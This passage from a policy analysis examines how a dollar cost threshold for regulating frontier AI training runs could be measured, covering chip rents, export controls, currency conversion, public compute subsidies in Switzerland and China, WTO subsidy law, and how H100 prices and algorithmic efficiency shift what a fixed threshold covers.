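Published prices for a chip-hour look similar in China and the United States. DeepSeek assumed $2 for an H800. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a 2026 paper on national AI projects, lists a later training stage of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 at 258,048 H800 hours and $0.53 million, which is $2.05 an hour. Olmo 3's developers used $2 for an H100 in the United States, as Clark did.

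The matching $2 prices are weak evidence that DeepSeek and the Olmo developers paid the same rent. Neither reported what it paid, and $2 is a convenient round number that other developers can copy. Denain and Wu assume a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, which puts V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The range matters more for bigger runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many hours as V3. At $2 an hour the run would cost $62 million, but it would pass $100 million at any rent above $3.24.

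US export controls should raise chip rents in China by restricting supply. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, and by January 2025 the slower H20 was the only chip of that generation that Chinese developers could still buy legally, according to Patel and colleagues. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls. So DeepSeek trained V3 on chips bought at pre-ban prices, while a competitor that started later would have had to pay what the remaining chips were worth in China.

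A ban also affects amortised cost. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use assumes that better chips keep arriving. If those chips can't legally enter a country, its old chips should lose value more slowly, and an inspector who applied the usual rate would put the wrong value on them.

Smuggling limits how far controls can push up the price, because buyers won't pay much more for a legal chip than a smuggler charges. Suppose a chip with its server costs $30,000 abroad and a smuggler adds 50%. By the formula from Cottier and colleagues, the first-year hardware cost rises from $1.10 to $1.64 per hour. Lower demand or state discounts on computing could offset the increase, so a treaty body could not safely assume that Chinese rents are higher or lower than American ones. It would have to collect quotes for the same chip, order size and contract length in both countries.

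Those quotes would miss some of the market, since a cloud company with smuggled chips is unlikely to advertise them. The Decoder reported that American officials suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s it wasn't allowed to have. A developer with banned chips has a reason to hide the chip-hours as well as the price.

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but bans on chip shipments. A cost trigger assumes that spending roughly tracks the amount of computing used. Where a government limits access to chips, a developer may have plenty of money but few chips to buy, or may pay a high price for a fairly modest training run.

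### Converting a bill from yuan

DeepSeek avoided currency conversion by assuming a price in dollars. Most Chinese developers keep their accounts in yuan, so applying a treaty's dollar threshold would require converting them.

Suppose a Chinese developer spends 600 million yuan on a model: 360 million on imported chips and the rest on electricity, buildings and wages. This split is invented, but the chips' share is within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for hardware. The example uses a market exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which Denain and Wu give as the average for 2025, and a purchasing-power-parity rate of 3.5, a round number close to the World Bank's recent figures for the whole Chinese economy.

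| Item | Yuan | At the market rate | At PPP | Chips at the market rate, the rest at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 360 million | $50.0 million | $102.9 million | $50.0 million |
| Electricity | 40 million | $5.6 million | $11.4 million | $11.4 million |
| Buildings | 50 million | $6.9 million | $14.3 million | $14.3 million |
| Wages | 150 million | $20.8 million | $42.9 million | $42.9 million |
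| Total | 600 million | $83.3 million | $171.4 million | $118.6 million |

The developer's cost is below a $100 million threshold at the market exchange rate and far above it at PPP. The PPP total is misleading because it includes the chips at $102.9 million, although the developer could have bought them abroad for $50 million.

Converting chips at the market rate and local items at PPP gives $118.6 million, 42% more than converting the whole bill at the market rate. If local items made up less than about 19% of the same total bill, the developer would stay under $100 million.

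Even then, a PPP rate for the whole economy may not suit AI researchers' salaries. If DeepSeek offers more than $1.3 million to promising candidates, it is paying something like an international salary, and converting that at PPP would roughly double it. Converting all the wages in the example at the market rate brings the total down to $96.5 million, below the threshold again. The parties could build a separate PPP rate for AI development, as economists have done for other sectors, but they would have to agree on what a Chinese researcher's work is worth compared with an American's.

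At the market rate, the original bill would reach exactly $100 million if the yuan strengthened from 7.2 to 6.0 per dollar. A treaty could reduce this effect by averaging the exchange rate over a year or more.

### Two prospectuses from 2026

Newer Chinese figures come from Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending on computing for research when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's total at $216 million from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and MiniMax's at $141 million in the year to September 2025. Each total covers work on several models.

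Z.ai reported its spending in yuan, so the dollar figure depends on the conversion method. Its $216 million corresponds to about 1.56 billion yuan, which would be $444 million at a PPP rate of 3.5 yuan per dollar. Splitting the bill for the mixed method would be hard because Z.ai relies mainly on outside computing services, whose fees cover the supplier's chips, electricity, buildings, staff and profit in one price. If three-quarters of the fee were for imported chips, the mixed method would give $273 million, but an inspector couldn't determine that share from the invoice alone. The disclosed sum also excludes the hardware that Z.ai owns.

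The prospectuses don't give the cost of individual models. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP and an assumed chip price. The shares they report imply about $27 million for Z.ai and $32 million for MiniMax, in each case for all the company's models in the period. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone, they estimate $5 million to $51 million. A $100 million trigger on the cost of a final run would therefore have covered neither company. A trigger of the same size on the cost of a year's research computing would have covered both, even at the market exchange rate.

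## Publicly paid computing: Switzerland's Apertus and China's compute subsidies

Z.ai rents most of its computing, so an inspector could at least read its bills. The Swiss team behind the language model Apertus probably has no bills for its training run, because it used Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer in Lugano. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025, along with its training data and code. Chinese cities and provinces also pay for developers' computing, usually through a discount on a commercial bill. A treaty with a cost trigger would need a rule on whether such public money counts toward a model's cost, and a way to measure it.

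### What Apertus used

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens using between 2,048 and 4,096 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an AI chip of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. They estimate that the run took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and around 6 million chip-hours.

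The Apertus team calls its figure of 6 million chip-hours an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early part of the run. The team also estimates that, with everything already working, the same training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Its energy estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) seems to rest on the 90-day figure, since 6 million chip-hours at the assumed 560 watts would use only 3.4 GWh. So even for a team that publishes its code and data, the chip-hour counts from which any cost calculation starts can differ by nearly 50%.

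CSCS engineers moved chips from other parts of Alps to finish in time for the release (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). Other scientists couldn't use those chips in the meantime, a cost that would not appear in the project's accounts.

The Swiss team released a successor in October 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) continued training the first models on new text, images and sound instead of starting again. The extra pretraining used 1.1 GWh and about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the whole project. A rule that counted only the new run would miss the 6 million or more chip-hours used to train the original model.

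### Three prices for one run

The first possible price is what the project paid, which seems to be nothing for chip-hours. The developers acknowledge a grant of time on Alps, and a release document from the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom (2025) puts CSCS's contribution to Apertus and related models at over 10 million chip-hours. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

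A second way to price the run is to take its share of the public money that pays for the machine. Fernandez (2025), in *CSCS Business Model for Partnerships*, lists a budget of 30 million francs for operations and 25 million for equipment. Alps has 10,752 GH200s, which could supply 94 million chip-hours in a year. Apertus used 6.4% of those hours, and the same share of the combined 55 million francs is 3.5 million francs.

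This figure is rough because the budget also pays for storage, other computers and weather forecasting, which pushes the estimate up, while Alps is never fully busy, which pushes it down. One year's equipment budget also isn't the price of the machine, because CSCS saves up over several years for large purchases. If Alps would otherwise have stood idle, the extra cost to the public was little more than the electricity. The centre's director estimated that keeping Alps running would cost 15 to 20 million francs (Euronews, 2024). If that is a yearly bill for running at the 11 megawatts the site can draw, the 5 GWh used for Apertus cost 0.8 to 1 million francs.

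The third price is what a cloud company would have charged. At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark and DeepSeek assumed, 6 million chip-hours would have cost $12 million.

CSCS also sells time on Alps. Swiss universities with a subscription pay 2.85 francs per hour for a four-chip node, while companies with large orders pay 10.18 francs. Fernandez attributes part of the difference to the greater risk of unused capacity when CSCS sells by the hour. The industry rate is probably the closest to an arm's-length price for Alps, although a Swiss company seems very unlikely to order the 1.5 million node-hours that Apertus used.

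The table shows what Apertus and a hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP on the same machine would cost at each price. At Apertus's speed, the hypothetical run would occupy nearly all of Alps's GH200s for a year. The table converts francs at $1.25, roughly the market rate in October 2025.

| Pricing method | Apertus | A 10^26 run on Alps |
|---|---|---|
| What the project paid for chip-hours | $0 | $0 |
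| Share of the CSCS budget | $4.4 million | $65 million |
| CSCS subscription rate for universities | $5.3 million | $79 million |
| Cloud price of $2 per chip-hour | $12 million | $178 million |
| CSCS rate for companies | $19 million | $283 million |

Apertus stays far below $100 million by every method. The larger run would cost more than $100 million at either commercial price and less at any of the public ones. The last two public figures would be zero if the taxpayer's share were not counted.

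### How compute vouchers work

Chinese local governments mostly subsidise computing that developers rent, using *compute vouchers* that cover part of the bill. Shenzhen's vouchers are specifically for training large AI models and for test runs of the trained models. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) explains how to redeem them.

A developer signs a contract with a computing company that the city has approved, receives a voucher, and pays the rest of the bill itself. Once the work is finished, the computing company claims the voucher's value from the city by submitting the invoice, bank records of the developer's payment, records of the computing, and evidence of the resulting model. The voucher can cover up to 50% of the settled bill, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) per developer. The Shenzhen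 Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's limit in 2024 was 3 million yuan a year.

Other places are less generous per customer, or at least spread the money differently.

| Issuer | Largest share of the bill | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for start-ups | 10 million yuan per developer |
| Shanghai | 30% | 600 million yuan for the whole programme |
| Jiangxi province | 20% | 1 million yuan per customer a year |

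The Shanghai figures come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The Jiangxi figures come from the province's voucher rules, the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), which took effect on 6 August 2026. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers, according to Lian (2026).

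Vouchers with limits like Shenzhen's can't do much to keep a developer under a $100 million trigger. A Shenzhen developer with a bill as large as DeepSeek-V3's stated cost, about 40 million yuan, could save a quarter of it, but the same voucher would take only 1.4% off a $100 million bill. Shanghai's programme could matter more, because the city's summary lists no limit per company. A developer with a $100 million bill that received the full 30% would pay $70 million and use up 36% of the fund.

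Jiangxi's discount is also uncertain until late in the process, because the province lowers the percentage for everyone if approved claims exceed the year's budget. A developer there could not know its net cost when training started, which is the date SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used for compute prices.

Vouchers leave good records, though. Shenzhen, Jiangxi and Beijing's E-Town technology zone all require that the parties to a subsidised deal have no ownership ties, so a laboratory can't claim vouchers for its parent company's chips. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), which sets the rules for joining the approved supplier list, requires suppliers to have a stated scale of charges and systems that log each customer's use. An inspector with access to those files would know the chip-hours, the full price and the public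 share. Combining subsidies doesn't hide much of the cost either, because the bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), a checklist for officials, limits all public aid for one project's computing to half of the contract value.

### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

The electricity discounts are harder to trace. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the power bills of large data centres by up to half, but only if the centres ran on Chinese chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) repeat the Financial Times's account, so they don't confirm it independently. The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) promises data centres stable, low-cost power, and its clauses on electricity don't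 mention chips.

The discount has little effect on the price of a training run. Suppose an Nvidia chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, and power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The electricity then costs about 6 cents an hour, or 3% of a $2 hourly rent. Wccftech, also citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the price of power brings the bill back to 6 cents. Since the subsidy roughly offsets the Chinese chip's lower efficiency, a treaty could probably ignore the subsidy.

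Discounts on hardware could matter more. Under its *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* (2025), Beijing E-Town refunds cloud companies up to 10% of what they spend on servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan a year. The largest hidden subsidy may be overbuilding. Some data centres from China's recent construction boom run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. If local governments or state-owned companies cover the losses on underused centres, customers can rent chips below full cost without a voucher.

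### American and European support

The United States and the EU also pay for computing. Since 2024 the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which American researchers apply for free computing. Some of it comes from government supercomputers, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate the rest. Like CSCS, the Department of Energy has two prices. Scientists get free time on its largest machines if they publish their results, and users who keep theirs private pay the full cost.

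American states support commercial data centres too. Virginia, which has the most, exempts large ones from sales tax on their equipment. The tax is 6% in the northern counties where most of the state's data centres are, so the exemption is worth about $60 million on $1 billion of servers, more than forty times the most that E-Town pays one company in a year. Because the exemption is uncapped, it can easily be worth more to a frontier developer than a generous-looking voucher.

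In 2024, the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four start-ups 2 million chip-hours each on two public supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. At Clark's $0.80 for an A100, the type of chip in Leonardo, each award was worth about $1.6 million. Subsidies would be harder to measure at the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that public bodies and companies would finance together. If a public body takes a stake in a centre and accepts a lower return than private investors would, it subsidises every customer by an amount that doesn't appear on any invoice.

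### What counts as a subsidy in trade law

Trade officials have argued for decades about how to value support like this. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, in force since 1995, a subsidy must involve a financial contribution by a government or *public body* that gives the recipient a benefit.

A financial contribution can be a transfer of money, such as a Shenzhen voucher, tax revenue that the state gives up, as with Virginia's exemption, or a service that the state provides, such as free hours on Alps. General infrastructure, such as a public road, doesn't count. Governments can act against a subsidy only if it is also *specific*, meaning that it favours certain companies or industries, so they normally couldn't act against cheap power offered to every factory in a province. The agreement bans outright any subsidy that depends on using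 domestic goods over imported ones, and the electricity discount for Chinese chips, as newspapers describe it, appears to be a subsidy of this kind.

The benefit of a subsidy is the difference between the recipient's terms and those available on the market. In a dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada argued that the cost to the government should matter, but the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, rejected this in 1999. For Apertus, the chip-hours cost the Swiss public about $4.4 million by the budget method but saved the project about $12 million at cloud prices. A treaty that used a model's "unsubsidised cost" would have to specify which of these measures applied. The benefit is probably the better choice for a trigger, since it shows what an unsupported developer would have had to pay for the same run.

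### Whose market supplies the benchmark

The agreement requires goods and services that a government supplies to be compared with market conditions in its own country. That works badly if the state dominates the home market, because private sellers then have to match its prices. The Appellate Body first accepted an alternative in 2004, in a case about Canadian timber. Canada's provinces own most of the country's forests, and the ruling allowed American officials to use prices from outside Canada if they showed that the provinces' dominance had distorted private prices. They also had to adjust the foreign prices to Canadian conditions.

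The United States then used foreign benchmarks against China, which challenged them. In 2011 the Appellate Body accepted one for hot-rolled steel because state-owned companies made about 96% of China's supply. But it agreed with China that majority state ownership alone doesn't make a company a public body. The company must have or exercise governmental authority. Under that test, a treaty inspector could not assume that every price a state-owned Chinese cloud company charges is a government price.

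A second Chinese case made foreign benchmarks harder to use. China started it in 2012, and in 2019 the Appellate Body found, with one member dissenting, that American officials had not adequately explained how the Chinese government's role had moved prices away from market levels. The United States objected strongly, and in 2022 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against up to $645 million of American trade a year. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

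China has a weaker legal position here than most countries because, when it joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted that other members could use outside benchmarks if they had special difficulty finding suitable Chinese ones. The two sides still disagreed over how much proof that required.

The same argument could arise over chip-hours. Suppose a Chinese developer's training run costs $60 million at its province's chip rents and $120 million at Singapore's. American officials would use the higher figure and attribute the low Chinese price to state-financed overbuilding, while Chinese officials would use the lower figure and attribute it to cheap power and land. Export controls complicate the comparison because the American government is partly responsible for the scarcity of Nvidia chips in China, and a foreign benchmark would not reflect that scarcity.

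### Unsubsidised cost in a treaty

A treaty could handle vouchers fairly easily by counting the full bill, including the city's share. This requires no foreign price and avoids the uncertainty over Jiangxi's final percentage. Tax exemptions are nearly as simple to add back, because the rate is public.

Subsidies to a developer's suppliers are harder to account for. A data centre that receives government money may keep it as profit instead of lowering its rents. In the timber case, the Appellate Body required evidence that a subsidy to one company had passed through to an unrelated buyer. A treaty inspector would need the data centre's accounts as well as the developer's, and might still be unable to tell what the rent would have been without the subsidy.

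The parties could value free time on a state-owned machine at either the operator's full cost or an outside price. Full cost suits a centre like CSCS, which publishes its budget and tariffs, but a government could lower the figure by moving buildings or staff into another budget. CSCS's tariffs already leave out floor space and the main cooling system. An outside price is harder to manipulate but reopens the dispute about benchmarks, unless the parties agree on one price list in advance, as with an imputed cost.

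Trade law also allows investigators to decide on the basis of the *facts available* when a company or government refuses to cooperate. A treaty could similarly value every chip-hour that a developer won't document at the highest cloud price, which would give developers a reason to disclose their records. Regulators would still need to know that the training run took place.

### A secret military project

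Most of this would not apply to a military laboratory that trains a model on its own ministry's computers. A subsidy under trade law involves a benefit passing from the state to a recipient, and here the state would be both giver and recipient. There is no rental contract or voucher, and the money for chips, power and staff may come from different budgets, some of them classified. WTO members can also withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, and military rivals would probably demand a similar exception in any treaty between them.

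Some physical signs would remain. At Apertus's energy use per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 74 GWh, or 34 megawatts for 90 days, excluding cooling. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice a new site with that much power, though they couldn't easily tell training from other computing. An inspector could roughly estimate the chip-hours from the power draw, but converting them to dollars would require a price per chip-hour, which the ministry never paid.

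## The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and what a fixed sum buys over time

To price the hours a ministry runs its own chips, an inspector would have to use a market rate. The obvious choice is the rental price of Nvidia's H100, the chip in Clark's calculation. Many cloud companies rent it out, and several firms now track the price. The record covers only this one chip and about three and a half years. In that time rents fell by more than 40% and then recovered much of the loss, so a fixed sum bought different amounts of computing from one year to the next.

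### H100 rents since 2023

Cloud companies first rented out H100s at about $4.70 an hour, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. The price passed $8 in 2023, when start-up founders were rushing to train a model to show investors before their next funding round.

Customers who committed for a year paid far less. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that estimated the value of DeepSeek's servers, publishes the longest public record of such contracts alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It surveys buyers and sellers and reports the range that covers the middle half of their prices. The table uses the midpoint of each range to estimate the cost of Clark's run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, including his 50% allowance for mishaps.

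| Period | One-year contract, per chip-hour | Cost of the 10^26 run | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $159 million | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $146 million | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $104 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $89 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $122 million | 8.2 × 10^25 |
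| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $125 million | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Clark's March 2024 figure of $2 an hour assumed a bulk discount, and ordinary customers on one-year contracts didn't get that price until the end of the year. Under a $100 million trigger, a developer whose training plan stayed the same would have had duties in 2024, none in October 2025, and duties again by March 2026.

Rents fell because supply caught up with demand. Cloud companies ordered chips at 2023 prices and received many of them after the rush had passed. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, counts more than 300 companies entering the rental market. The index from Silicon Data, another price-tracking firm, fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Most observers expected rents to drop further with the arrival of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply.

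SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise in demand to AI coding tools, image and video generators, and newly funded laboratories all needing chips at once. Supply also tightened. Memory chips cost four or five times as much as a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. The largest laboratories renewed their contracts for old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

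Old chips kept their value partly because they are good enough for many jobs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download and run give older chips a longer useful life than accountants usually assume. Ornn sells price data and SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, so both have a commercial interest in the market, but their explanations fit the prices.

*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's price on Ornn's index then rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. Without Clark's allowance for mishaps, a run just above 10^26 FLOP costs $93 million at the lower price and $114 million at the higher one. SB 1047 would have used the price at the start of training, so a developer would have had duties if it started this run in early September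 but not if it started a month earlier.

Signals from the end of November conflict. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded another weekly gain for the H100 and opposite moves for the two Blackwell chips in its title. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Parekh also expects restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free more capacity for American laboratories. If so, a US security policy would lower the measured cost of American developers' training runs, and other parties to a treaty would probably notice.

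### List prices and negotiated prices

Cloud companies' advertised prices vary far more than the prices large customers pay. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s listed from $1.38 an hour on small clouds to $12.29 on the largest, with Google at about $11.06. Clark's run would cost $72 million at the lowest of these prices and $640 million at the highest. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs.

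List prices for *on-demand* chips, which customers can rent without a commitment, move slowly because cloud companies leave the price alone until the chips are either mostly idle or fully booked. Private contracts account for most rental spending. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis stopped giving an on-demand price for the H100 and marked it "Sold Out". A regulator that used published rates during a shortage could therefore price a training run at a rate nobody could get.

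An index of completed rentals gave $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes warns that the two figures come from different samples and dates, so they aren't directly comparable. A treaty would still have to specify one of them. Without the allowance for mishaps, the 10^26 run costs $95 million at the first price and $123 million at the second. The RAISE Act's original wording specified "published" prices, which would have pointed to the higher figure.

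SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, in Silicon Data's estimates of future rents, long contracts sometimes cost more per hour than on-demand chips because some companies will pay extra to be sure of having the hardware. A treaty body therefore cannot assume that a big customer gets a discount.

### The long-run fall in the cost of computing

Over longer periods computing does get cheaper, because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4's hardware comes from Hobbhahn and colleagues, who estimated that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the yearly improvement is 10^0.14, or about 1.38. A dollar buys 38% more computing each year and twice as much after a little over two years. For a fixed number of operations,

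cost after *t* years = cost now ÷ 1.38^*t*

A 10^26 FLOP run that cost $104 million in 2024 would cost about $40 million in 2027. If the threshold also rose with consumer prices, as SB 1047's would have, and inflation were 3% a year, it would reach $109 million, enough to buy about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A joint test of compute and cost would then no longer cover models between 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, would cost $79 million and bring no duties, although a run half that size would have brought them in 2024.

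Cottier and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the estimate. It measures performance on 32-bit numbers and misses the one-off gains from shorter number formats, such as the 8-bit format in Clark's example, so the true improvement may have been faster. It also treats progress as smooth, whereas chips improve in jumps when a new model comes out.

If the one-year H100 rent had followed the trend from early 2024, it would have been about $1.64 by October 2025, close to the actual midpoint of $1.70. (Starting from early 2023, the trend gives $1.36, which is a worse fit.) By April 2026 the trend implied about $1.40, but customers were paying $2.40. The trend tracks the purchase price of hardware relative to its performance, while rents also depend on how many chips are available.

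Newer chips didn't help much during the shortage either. In September the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 on Ornn's index, about 2.1 times the H100's price. By Nvidia's specifications, it does about 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100. If developers used both chips equally well, switching to the B200 would have cut the cost of a run by less than a tenth.

A trigger that relies on computing getting steadily cheaper could be wrong for years at a time. At October's $2.74 an hour, and with Clark's allowance, $100 million buys only 7 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. At that price, a cost trigger alone might have covered some models just under 10^26 FLOP that a compute trigger would miss, which hardly anyone expected in 2024.

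### Rising budgets and better methods

The largest developers were spending more even as the price of computing fell. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from cloud prices grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

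The cost of frontier training runs has probably grown by less than 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold after inflation between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year on average. That would put the record at around $400 million in 2023 dollars. At 2.4 times a year, it would be nearly $750 million. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, however, so the true record may be higher.

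Even the slower growth changes what a fixed threshold covers. In 2023, $100 million was two and a half times the amortised cost of GPT-4, then the most expensive training run on record by that measure. It is now about a quarter of the cost of the most expensive run. Some models trained with 10^26 operations fall below a $100 million threshold as chips get cheaper, but the threshold also covers more developers as budgets rise. Whether a treaty should raise or lower it depends on whether the parties want to cover the few biggest projects or every model above a certain capability.

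The second aim is much harder, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this *algorithmic efficiency* improves about sixfold a year. Anthropic's 2026 models are consistent with that trend, since most of them were trained with under 10^26 operations.

Together, the two trends multiply what a dollar of training buys by about 8.3 each year. At that rate, the cost of matching a $104 million model's capabilities would fall to about $180,000 in three years. That figure is unreliable, since the sixfold annual efficiency gain is an average over benchmarks and may not last. But if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the cost would still fall to about $1.5 million.

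*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes a licensing system for frontier AI modelled on aircraft certification, estimated that a training run that cost more than $150 million would cost $1 million by 2028. That is a 150-fold fall in four years, or 3.5-fold a year. Hardware getting cheaper at the 38% rate would bring $150 million down only to about $41 million, so better methods would have to contribute the rest, about 2.5-fold a year.

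The projection more naturally refers to the cost of a given level of capability, and on that reading it looks reasonable or even conservative. GPT-4's final run cost $78 million at cloud prices. DeepSeek-V3, a model at least as good that came out 21 months later, cost $5.6 million by its developer's count, a 14-fold fall, or about 4.5-fold a year. If the projection were about the price of a fixed number of operations, it would be badly wrong, because at one-year contract rates Clark's run cost more in April 2026 than at the end of 2024.

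This comparison slightly overstates the trend, because DeepSeek could use methods that other laboratories had paid to discover, and its figure excludes the cost of its own experiments. But any later developer can also use earlier discoveries, and a trigger based on the final run would exclude experiments too. If the projection holds, a developer in 2028 could match a $150 million model from 2024 for $1 million, or 1% of a $100 million threshold.

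### Ways to adjust the threshold

A treaty could tie its threshold to consumer prices or computing prices, or have a committee reset it on fixed dates. The table applies different formulas to a $100 million threshold set in 2024, assuming that the long-run hardware trend holds and consumer prices rise 3% a year. In 2024, $100 million bought 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP at Clark's price.

| Adjustment | Threshold in 2027 | FLOP it buys |
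|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Consumer prices | $109 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Computing prices | $38 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Computing prices and sixfold yearly efficiency gains | $176,000 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

Adjusting a fine by a general price index works well because it keeps the burden on a company roughly constant. For a dollar threshold, the same adjustment is worse than none when computing is getting cheaper, and in a shortage the index rises too slowly. One-year H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while consumer prices rose much more slowly.

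An index of computing prices solves this problem, but, like a fixed price list, it turns the cost trigger into a compute trigger. If *P* is the price of one operation, the threshold in a later year is

$100 million × (*P* later ÷ *P* in 2024)

and dividing by the later price to find the number of operations cancels it out. What remains is $100 million divided by the 2024 price, a fixed number of FLOP. The index would be worth having only if the trigger counted other spending as well, such as data, in which case it should apply to the computing part alone.

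The parties would also have to choose an index, and the threshold would depend on which one they chose. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite of many kinds of rental price, which gives more weight to the biggest clouds. It fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. A $100 million threshold tied to the composite would have fallen to $99 million over that period, while one tied to the firm's own one-year contract prices would have risen to $138 million. SemiAnalysis also says it may refine the composite's inputs and parameters, and such a revision could decide which developers have duties under the treaty.

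Any index of a single chip also goes out of date. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised on-demand prices for three age groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. Some of this reflects changes in which chips were on offer, which is also a problem for an index. A treaty body would have to move its index from one chip generation to the next and decide how much better each new chip was. Prices for AI output would be no substitute, because Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that they and chip rents moved in opposite directions this year.

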